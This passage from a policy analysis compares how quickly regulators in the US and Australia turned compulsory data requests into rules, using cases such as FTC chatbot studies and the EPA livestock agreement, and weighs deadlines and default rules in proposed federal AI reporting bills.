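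The bureau's rule lasted four months. Under the Congressional Review Act, both houses of Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the president signs the resolution. A new Congress can also cancel rules that agencies finished in the last months of the previous one. In 2025 that covered rules finished since around August 2024, including the bureau's, which it finished in November. The Senate voted 51 to 47 to cancel the rule, the House agreed, and Trump signed the resolution on 9 May 2025. The bureau can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

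If the bureau had finished the rule by July 2024, 33 months after its orders, opponents in Congress would have needed an ordinary law to overturn it. That usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, and they had 51. The bureau's new head could still have repealed the rule, but only through a new rulemaking that courts could review.

### Three FTC studies

The FTC used 6(b) orders for its studies of social media, AI partnerships and companion chatbots. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they gathered and used personal data. Its staff reported in September 2024, 45 months later, that the companies collected enormous amounts of data, that some could keep it indefinitely, and that many treated teenagers much like adults. The staff urged Congress to pass a privacy law.

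Most of the practices described in the FTC's report dated from 2019 and 2020. By the time it was published, Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta, Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it X, and millions of people had started using chatbots. The FTC tightened its rule on children's privacy in January 2025, but it had started reviewing that rule in 2019, before it sent the orders that led to the report.

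The study of AI partnerships took a quarter as long. The FTC (2025) published the staff report on 17 January 2025, just under twelve months after the orders. The report did not propose a rule, but it warned that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers and make it harder for developers to change cloud providers.

The narrower subject probably helped, since staff had to examine a few partnerships among five companies instead of everything nine companies did with personal data. The change of administration may also have served as a deadline, because the report came out three days before Trump's inauguration.

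The companion chatbot study is still open. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave the seven companies 45 days to respond, so the first answers were due around the end of October 2025. Fifteen months after the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published a report or proposed a rule.

States have not waited for the FTC. California's legislature passed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on the day the FTC announced its study of how companies protected children, according to DLA Piper (2025). The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than four months after the FTC's announcement. It made California the first state to require specific safety protocols for these products.

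By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many of them copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She works for a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, and others would dispute that these measures are ineffective. Still, the FTC has held the seven companies' answers for about a year, and a short public summary of what the companies do, published in early 2026, might have improved some of these bills.

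Character.AI, one of the seven, may not exist in its present form when the report comes out. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational problems, and expected to find a buyer by early December, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

### Australia: binding codes first, questions second

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also questioned Character.AI, but only after it had registered binding rules. In July 2024 it asked industry associations to draft codes to protect children from pornography and other harmful material. It objected to one draft because the measures for companion chatbots did not cover similar features on social media and messaging services. The associations submitted final drafts in July 2025, and eSafety registered the last six codes on 9 September. Baker McKenzie's *Australia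 Phase 2 Online Safety Codes registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025) gave their effective date as 9 March 2026.

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent compulsory notices to four AI companion companies: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The questions covered only July to September 2025, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* page. eSafety warned at the time that a company that failed to answer risked a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

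The findings came out on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issues legal notices to AI companion providers*. eSafety reported that none of the four providers had meaningful age checks during the period. Three did not direct users to crisis support when they detected signs of self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation.

Five months is the shortest time to a report in the table. The regulator had few companies to cover, a three-month period to ask about, and a published list of government expectations to compare the answers with. The codes had been in force for two weeks when it released the findings. They required companion chatbots to block sexually explicit content or check users' ages, and to provide crisis information. Breaching a direction to comply carried a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The regulator could therefore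 enforce rules against the problems it had found, whereas the FTC, after its report on social media, could act only by proving a breach of more general law.

All four companies made or promised changes after receiving the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from the country, Chai restricted chat to paying subscribers, and Nomi promised better age checks.

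The notices may not have caused these changes, since the codes were about to take effect and Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from American families. A Reuters review, reported in iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*, gives some idea of what the codes achieved without individual questioning. A week before the deadline, nine of the 50 most popular text-based AI products had introduced or announced age checks, and 11 had content filters for everyone or planned to block Australians. The other 30 had taken no apparent steps. The regulator's questions may have got the attention of companies that would otherwise have ignored the codes, but four companies are too few to tell, and Nomi had only made a promise.

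On 25 November 2026 the Australian parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, a law that requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Fines can reach A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) explains that the law covers AI chatbots and replaces the codes with a single duty. Platforms will also have to submit risk assessments at least once a year and notify the regulator before making risky changes.

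The notices did not prompt this law, which Australians had been arguing about for two years, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*. But the findings may have supported one late addition. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed an amendment to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The government backed it.

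Critics say the law is vague. DIGI, an industry group that led the drafting of the AI code, also called the process rushed. Like the European Commission under the AI Act, the regulator will have to work out what a general duty requires in practice. The annual risk assessments could help if the regulator uses them to write more specific guidance.

### How long safety rules usually take

The best-known measurement of the speed of US rulemaking comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue a standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

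OSHA took longer to adopt rules than some other federal agencies. The EPA took about a third less time and the Transportation Department at most half as long, judging by the auditors' comparison in Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). That would put the EPA's average at around five years and the Transportation Department's at under four.

The three requests in the table that led to a final rule took less time than OSHA's average, but the two periods start at different points. GAO counted from when OSHA first announced that it was working on a subject, while the table counts from the order for data. GAO's figures also cover only finished standards, so they leave out those still in progress when GAO reported in 2012, including silica (begun in 1997), beryllium (2000), and walking and working surfaces (2003). OSHA finished these three in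 2016 and early 2017, after roughly 19, 17 and 13 years.

On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal. Agencies gather their evidence during this stage, and better information could speed it up. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically feasible and affordable in every industry it covers. Its staff visited workplaces to find out, but in practice only where the employer agreed. Officials said that designing a survey and getting it through the budget office took at least a year. By contrast, mine safety officials told GAO that their inspectors visited every mine at least twice a year, and that the knowledge inspectors gained helped in writing standards.

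The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed delays mostly on added procedures, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. GAO classed problems with data as secondary. A compulsory request does little about added procedures and nothing about changing priorities, but it can help with court review, since an agency with good evidence has a better chance of winning.

In January 1989, after 15 months of work, OSHA issued its fastest standard, which set new exposure limits for hundreds of substances at once. A federal appeals court threw out all of the limits in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the limit was feasible. A court could throw out a rule for AI developers for the same reason if an agency hurries it without evidence for each requirement.

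### What the faster cases had in common

The strongest evidence is that standards with deadlines took less time. Congress or the courts set time limits for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those nine took about 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference, because for at least three of the nine Congress also excused OSHA from some procedures, such as taking comments on the proposal. Congress may also set deadlines for problems that are easier to solve. But the power-plant rule, which also had a court-enforced deadline, fits the pattern.

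The speed of data collection also affects how long a rule takes. The EPA published its power-plant data after seven months and finished the rule 17 months later. The FCC waited about 26 months for its data on business lines and then took another 26 to finish. More than two-thirds of the difference in total time arose before the FCC had its data, partly because the EPA got its questions through paperwork clearance in about five months, while the FCC needed about twenty.

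It also helped if the agency had a rule in mind when it wrote the questions. The EPA's two requests and the FCC's were all meant to inform particular regulations. Two of the three led to final rules, and a new administration stopped the third. None of the FTC's three studies has led to a rule. The FTC usually sends 6(b) orders to learn about a market, so this doesn't show that it failed. But it suggests that a study of AI developers is unlikely to lead to a safety rule unless the agency promises to consider one.

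Acting quickly did not guarantee that a policy would last. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for AI developers faster than any other agency in the table, but the scheme ended when Trump took office. OSHA spent more than eight years on a standard to prevent injuries from repetitive work and finished it in November 2000, just after a presidential election. The next Congress cancelled it within four months.

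A rule has to be final by about the 42nd month of a 48-month presidential term to be safe from quick cancellation by the next Congress. An agency that works as fast as the EPA did on power plants would therefore have to send its orders by the 18th month and publish its questions for paperwork clearance about five months before that. At the payment bureau's pace, the orders would have to go out by the fifth month, and at the FCC's pace, one term wouldn't be long enough.

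For Trump's current term, the safe date falls around July 2028. If an agency sent orders to AI developers in January 2027, it would have 18 months to finish the rule, six fewer than the EPA needed. It could still meet the date if it sent the orders to fewer than ten companies and published a draft rule with them. Missing the date would matter only if the next president and both houses of Congress opposed the rule, but this happened to earlier rules after the elections of 2000 and 2024.

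### Delays beside the pace of AI

Power-plant boilers last for decades, so the plants the EPA regulated in 2011 were largely the ones it had tested in 2010. AI developers replace their products much faster. Anthropic released new Claude models in February, May, August, September, October and November 2025, an average of one every two months, and releases came at least as often in 2026.

| Time taken | Months | New models at one every two months |
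|---|---|---|
| Australia's report on AI companions | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| FTC report on AI partnerships | 12 | 6 |
| EPA power-plant rule | 24 | 12 |
| FTC report on social media | 45 | 22 or 23 |
| Average OSHA standard | 93 | 46 or 47 |

Counting releases somewhat overstates how quickly answers go out of date, because many new models are modest improvements on the last one. A better measure is whether the old answers still help to decide the rule. A test result for a particular model may lose most of its value within a year, but information on whether developers let test agents reach the open internet, or how long they keep logs, remains useful until they change the practice.

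New risks can also appear that the questions didn't cover. The FTC would have learned little about agents that break into other companies' systems even from a timely report on companion chatbots, so it had to send new demands after the incidents of summer 2026.

In the earlier example of a practice with an even chance of being dangerous, waiting was worthwhile only if a conclusive answer arrived within about 40 months. The FTC's social media study would have exceeded that limit by five months, and its AI partnerships study would have met it easily. If there was also an even chance that developers had replaced the practice by the time the answer arrived, the limit was 30 months, not counting the time needed to write the rule.

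An agency can shorten the wait by publishing results as they come in. NHTSA released its first crash data about a year after its order and has updated the figures regularly since. The FTC usually publishes one report at the end of a study. A regulator of AI developers could publish basic facts within a few months of the first answers, such as how many developers isolate their test agents, and take longer over questions that need careful analysis.

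## When collecting data takes the place of making rules

Some agencies collect data for years and never make the decision it was meant to inform, which can be called "substitution." The clearest case is an agreement the EPA offered livestock farms in 2005. The farms paid for a study of their air pollution, and the agency promised not to sue them while it worked out how to use the results. The EPA gave up on that work in October 2026.

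### Twenty years of studying livestock farms

Manure and animal feed give off ammonia, hydrogen sulphide, fine particles and other pollutants. A farm that emits enough of them needs a permit under the Clean Air Act. In the late 1990s the EPA realised it couldn't reliably estimate how much a particular farm emitted, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Eleven Years After Agreement, EPA Has Not Developed Reliable Emission Estimation Methods* (2017). Pork, egg and other producers proposed a joint study in 2002. After more than two years of negotiation, the agency published its offer to farms in the *Animal Feeding Operations Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2005).

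Each farm that signed paid a small civil penalty and up to $2,500 towards the study. In return, the EPA would not sue it for certain breaches of the Clean Air Act and of two laws on reporting hazardous releases. The protection would end once the agency had published methods for estimating emissions and the farm had applied for any permit it needed. It would also end if the agency declared that it couldn't produce them. The EPA signed 2,568 agreements covering about 13,900 farms in 42 states, including more than 90% of the country's largest farms.

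The farms joined by choice, although the threat of a lawsuit gave them a strong reason to. The case therefore shows how a study can replace a decision, but not whether compulsory requests make that more or less likely.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring ends | 2007 | Early 2010 |
| First final methods | 2009 | Never |
| Farms have permits and pollution controls | 2010 | Never under the agreement |

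University researchers monitored 27 barns, lagoons and similar sources on 23 farms for about $15 million. In 2012 the EPA published draft methods for 8 of the 36 combinations of pollutant and source it had planned to cover. The next year its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, advised against using them for any farm outside the study, partly because the sample was too small. Members of the public had raised the same concern in 2005, and GAO in 2008.

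Work then nearly stopped. The inspector general found that key experts had retired, that managers had moved the remaining staff to other work, and that the agency had stopped paying for the contract to analyse the data. In January 2017 the agency hired one employee and a student contractor to finish the job. The inspector general identified the underlying causes as weaknesses in the data, uncertainty about how to answer the expert panel, and a lack of expertise and resources. A lawyer at Earthjustice attributed much of the problem to the farm lobby's power, according to Wisconsin Watch's *EPA still lacks method for measuring CAFO air pollution* (2023). Both explanations could be right, since an agency under industry pressure may choose not to staff the work.

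The EPA released new drafts between 2020 and 2022. NMPF told dairy farmers in *EPA Releases Draft NAEMS Dairy Emission Models* (2022) that the agency planned to finish by the end of 2023. The agency later moved the date to "Winter 2025", according to EPA's *National Air Emissions Monitoring Study*. On 30 October 2026, days before the midterm elections, EPA (2026) announced that it would not finalise the methods because the data were "too old and too limited". The announcement dated the data to 2005–2007, although the inspector general had found that monitoring continued until early 2010. AgriNews' *EPA brings closure to longtime air agreement uncertainty* (2026) reports that the agency will notify the signatories and then end the agreement.

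The inspector general reported civil penalties of $200 to $1,000. A farm that paid the $1,000 maximum and the full $2,500 for the study spent $3,500 on about twenty years of protection, or about $175 a year.

The EPA will be free to sue again when the agreement ends. Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA will abandon efforts to control air pollution from factory farms* (2026) quotes Tarah Heinzen, legal director of the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, who points out that large emitters still need permits but doesn't expect this administration to enforce that requirement. Heinzen is a long-standing critic who described flaws in the study's design in *Recent Developments in the Quantification and Regulation of Air Emissions* (2015). Congress also exempted farms from one emissions reporting law in 2018, and the EPA extended the exemption to another in 2019. A federal court upheld the extension in August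 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Rule Exempting Animal Farms From Emissions Reporting Upheld* (2025). Environmental groups appealed, and the case was still open in July 2026, according to Burris's *Kentucky joins states asking appeals court to not require reporting of livestock* (2026).

### How it happens, and what outsiders can see

Requesting data is an easy way for an agency to respond to public alarm, because it looks active and no company has to change what it does. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as measures that both large AI developers and safety advocates already support. That agreement makes a reporting law easier to pass, but it also lets lawmakers put off the measures that are disputed. Outsiders can check whether an agency announcing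 a request names the decision the data will inform or only a subject, as the FTC did with its January 2024 orders on AI partnerships.

An agency can also demand more proof as the data come in. The livestock study was meant to let the EPA and farmers "reasonably determine" who needed a permit, but the agency never said how large an error it would accept, so critics could treat any error as disqualifying. When the EPA gave up, the president of the National Pork Producers Council said that every farm is different and no single model fits them all. Farms do differ, but the same objection would apply to any study, however large.

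The accuracy an agency needs depends on the decision. Suppose a farm needs a permit if it emits more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year, and its true emissions may be up to 50% above or below the estimate. A farm with an estimate above 500 tons certainly needs a permit, and one with an estimate below about 167 tons doesn't. Only the farms in between need better measurements. The EPA had evidence of some clear cases before the study began. In a 2003 enforcement case, monitors recorded 550 and 700 tons of particles a year at two large egg farms. An agency that doesn't write down the accuracy it needs before it starts collecting data is likely to delay decisions it could already make.

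Waiting for data can hold up other work too. By 2017 the EPA had put off answering a 2009 petition to regulate livestock farms as a category of polluter and a 2011 petition to regulate ammonia nationally. It had also postponed guidance on whether a farm with several barns counts as one source of pollution or several, which is largely a legal question. Outsiders can check for delay by looking for missing milestones and long gaps between public updates. The inspector general found, for example, that the EPA had not updated the public on the methods since 2013.

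A new administration can drop the work, as happened with the methane request, so the work is at risk if an agency's next milestone falls after an election. Four presidents, from both parties, held office without finishing the livestock methods, so no single president was responsible for those delays. But the last attempt was badly timed, because the EPA released its complete drafts on 14 November 2024, nine days after Trump won the election. In a letter published by NPPC (2024), producers asked for another 180 days to comment, and the comment period eventually ran until August 2025, when Trump's appointees were in charge.

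Standing reporting duties are also vulnerable to repeal. About 8,200 large emitters of greenhouse gases must report to the EPA each year, according to Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end the duty permanently for 46 source categories. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then postponed the next reports until 30 October 2026, by which time the agency expected to have finished the repeal.

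Companies protected from lawsuits during a study have a reason to want it to continue. For the farms, each year without final methods was another year without a federal lawsuit or a new permit. The agreement required the EPA to end the protection for any type of source it couldn't develop methods for. In 2013 the expert panel concluded that there weren't enough data to estimate one group of pollutants from chicken houses, but four years later the agency still hadn't declared that it couldn't estimate them, and the protection continued.

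Community and environmental groups argued in court that the EPA's emissions agreements with industry were really rules, which the agency had made without following the proper procedure. A federal appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one (JURIST, *Federal appeals court rejects challenge to EPA-industry emissions agreements*, 2007). According to McEowen's *EPA consent agreements with participating AFOs upheld*, the court treated the agreements as enforcement decisions, which it had no power to review. A protection with no fixed end date is a warning sign for outsiders. If AI developers receive legal protection for reporting incidents, it should expire on a set day, even if the regulator hasn't finished its work.

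Finally, the data may become outdated as the technology changes. By 2026 many farms had closed or modernised their barns. The EPA gave this as a reason for stopping, though its own delays had let the data get so old. AI developers could make the same argument after a year or two. Outsiders can compare the age of the data with how often companies change the practice the data describe.

The table applies some of these signs to two sets of AI requests.

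| | Livestock agreement | FTC study of companion chatbots | European Commission's August 2026 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency name a decision and a date? | Both | Neither | A decision, on whether developers comply, but no date |
| Did it protect firms from lawsuits in the meantime? | Yes, with no fixed end | No | No |
| How old are the answers? | At least 16 years when the EPA gave up | About 13 months | About two months |

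The FTC's study looks more likely than the Commission's requests to end without a decision. The livestock agreement specified a decision and a date but still failed, so specifying them is not enough.

### What reporting can achieve without a new rule

A study that doesn't lead to a rule may still be worthwhile. The answers can help officials enforce existing laws or lawmakers write new ones, and companies may behave better because they have to report. Data from a standing reporting requirement can also support rules that nobody had planned when the requirement began. According to Utility Dive, many people who opposed ending greenhouse gas reporting told the EPA that it had used the reports to set emission limits for power plants, landfills and oil and gas operations.

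Economists have tested whether disclosure alone changes behaviour by comparing firms that had to disclose with similar firms that didn't. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts. A 1996 federal law required suppliers to report on water quality every year, and the larger ones had to mail the report to customers. The larger suppliers reduced their violations of drinking-water standards by 30–44%.

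Mining provides a particularly clean test. Since 2010, mining companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety records. The government already published these records online, so the law revealed nothing new. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines under other ownership and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. They concluded that wider awareness of the records mattered more than their being public.

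Companies' reported figures can also overstate how much they have improved. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that US power plants required to report their greenhouse gases cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned plants too small to report shifted some emissions to them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports of toxic releases with readings from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large drops that factories reported.

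A later analysis with better data did not support the most famous finding in this field. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the county introduced the grades, and that illness then fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

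The studies of water and mining also don't show that disclosure can replace a rule, because both industries already had binding standards. The studies mostly measured how often firms broke those standards, and they found that disclosure improved compliance. The power-plant study comes closer to testing disclosure alone, and it found a smaller effect.

In all these cases, customers, investors or neighbours could see the information. Most answers to a 6(b) order or an Article 91 request stay confidential, so customers and investors can't react to them. A company might still improve because it expects officials to read its answers, but these studies didn't test that.

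The size of the effect matters too. A 13% cut in injuries is valuable when injuries are common. If developers' current practices carried a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, the same proportional cut would still leave an 8.7% chance.

A decision not to regulate can also be right, but the agency has to answer the question it set out to answer and give reasons that others can contest. The FCC did both with business lines in 2017. In its announcement on livestock, the EPA explained why the data couldn't support national methods, but it didn't say whether large farms emit enough to need permits.

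The study's science adviser had offered a partial answer years earlier. The adviser's analysis suggested that pork and egg farms would often emit more than 100 pounds of ammonia a day, the threshold for reporting it, but were unlikely to emit 250 tons a year of inhalable particles or of organic vapours, the level that triggers a permit in areas with clean air. The analysis didn't cover areas with poor air, where the thresholds are lower. The EPA could have published a similar provisional finding and ended the protection for the farms most likely to need permits. Environmental groups or farmers might have sued, but a court would then have had a decision to review.

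### Safeguards that force a decision

An agency can easily state in its request what it will decide and by when, which lets outsiders notice if it is late. But nobody could enforce the timetable in the EPA's 2005 notice.

Congress can set a deadline that outsiders can enforce in court. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, but can't supervise how it pursues a general goal. So a court could enforce a duty to "issue a rule on testing agents, or publish a decision that none is needed, by 1 June 2028", but could do little to enforce a duty to "address the risks of AI agents". Even a well-drafted deadline works slowly, because outsiders usually have to wait for the agency to miss it, sue, and then wait again for the new date.

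A default rule is stronger because it takes effect if the agency does nothing. Congress used this method for hazardous waste after losing patience with the EPA. In 1976 it had given the agency 18 months to write its main waste rules, and the agency took more than three years. In 1984 amendments, Congress set dates on which companies would be banned from putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills and similar sites, unless the EPA had issued treatment standards by then. The dates ran from November 1986, for solvents and dioxins, to 8 May 1990.

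Congress also included a milder default for some of the intermediate dates. If the EPA missed one of them, companies could still use a landfill that met certain technical requirements, as long as they certified that no practical treatment was available. The agency missed some of these dates, but it issued the last set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the complete ban would have taken effect.

A default rule can make delay cost companies money instead of saving it. In the earlier invented example, a rule costs the industry 8 a year, so each year of delay saves it 8. If Congress adds a crude default that costs the industry 12 a year, each year under the default costs 4 more than the proper rule would, so companies have a reason to send the agency good data quickly. If livestock farms above a certain size had needed permits from 2010 unless the EPA had finished its methods, the farmers' associations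 would probably have demanded faster work instead of more time to comment.

The disadvantage is that Congress has to write the default while it still knows little. An AI law might cut all test agents off from the live internet on a set date unless the regulator issued a different rule. That could stop useful safety tests that need real websites. A deadline with a severe default may also lead the regulator to make mistakes. In 1992 an appeals court struck down parts of the waste standards that the EPA had issued on the last day allowed. For AI, a milder default might be better at first, such as requiring a person to watch any test agent with internet access.

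Defaults can also protect companies from slow officials. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine AI models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that a developer be free to release its model when that period ends, unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons in writing. Under this default the public bears the risk if officials are slow, whereas under the 1984 waste law the industry did. Lawmakers should decide who will bear that risk before they set a deadline.

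Another safeguard is to let the power to collect data expire, so that lawmakers have to review it. But if Congress does nothing, the government loses the information and still has no rule, which suits a company that wants neither. Expiry works better if the agency must publish its decision several months beforehand, so that Congress can take it into account.

Published reasons for inaction help too. Anyone can petition a US agency for a rule, and the agency is supposed to answer within a reasonable time. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the EPA couldn't refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars without giving reasons based on the Clean Air Act. But an agency can avoid giving reasons by not answering. The 2009 livestock petition had been pending for eight years when the inspector general reported. A law could treat silence after a set date as a refusal,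 which the petitioners could challenge in court.

Of these safeguards, only a default rule protects the public while the agency delays. Deadlines and requirements to publish reasons are still useful because they are easier to enact and leave the agency free to decide that no rule is needed.

### Four bills in Congress

None of the four main federal bills on AI reporting had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

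| Bill | What the government or public would learn | Date for deciding on binding limits | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Results of government tests, with access to code and model weights | None, but a plan for Congress within 360 days | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | None reported; main duties expire after three years | Draft of June 2026, since split up |
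| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | None reported | In a House committee; under revision |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Serious incidents, which the Commerce Department would pass on to Congress | None reported | Not passed |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to tying data collection to a decision by a set date. The bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned. But Congress wouldn't have to vote on the plan, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

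The Great American AI Act began as a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would apply its strictest duties to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that independent auditors would check every six months whether each developer was following its own safety plan. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would thus hold developers to safety plans they write themselves. One safety group complained that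 it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft would also stop states from regulating how developers build models. This freeze and the federal audit and transparency duties would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress did nothing, states could regulate again, so developers that fear fifty different laws would have a reason to ask for a lasting federal law. But the audits would stop on the same day, just when states needed the information to write their own rules.

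Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act's requirements would depend on the developer's size. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

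The elections of 3 November changed the plan for the FRONTIER Act. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. The reporting, disclosure and aud requirements would give officials and the public more information, but apart from the change on state laws, nothing described in the roundup would limit what developers do.

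According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Congress would then be less likely to learn of incidents from the press, but it would have no duty to respond.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need in the Senate. Trump could also veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. A law that only requires reports has the best chance of passing, but that is also how reporting tends to start taking the place of rules. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed combining compulsory incident reports with a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If Congress won't grant that power, it could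 still require the Commerce Department to issue a containment rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. The deadline should be short, because a newly elected Congress could quickly cancel a rule issued around the end of 2028, which is when the decision would fall if Congress passed the law in mid-2027 and allowed 18 months. With 12 months, the department would have to decide by mid-2028, about the last date when a rule would be safe from quick cancellation.
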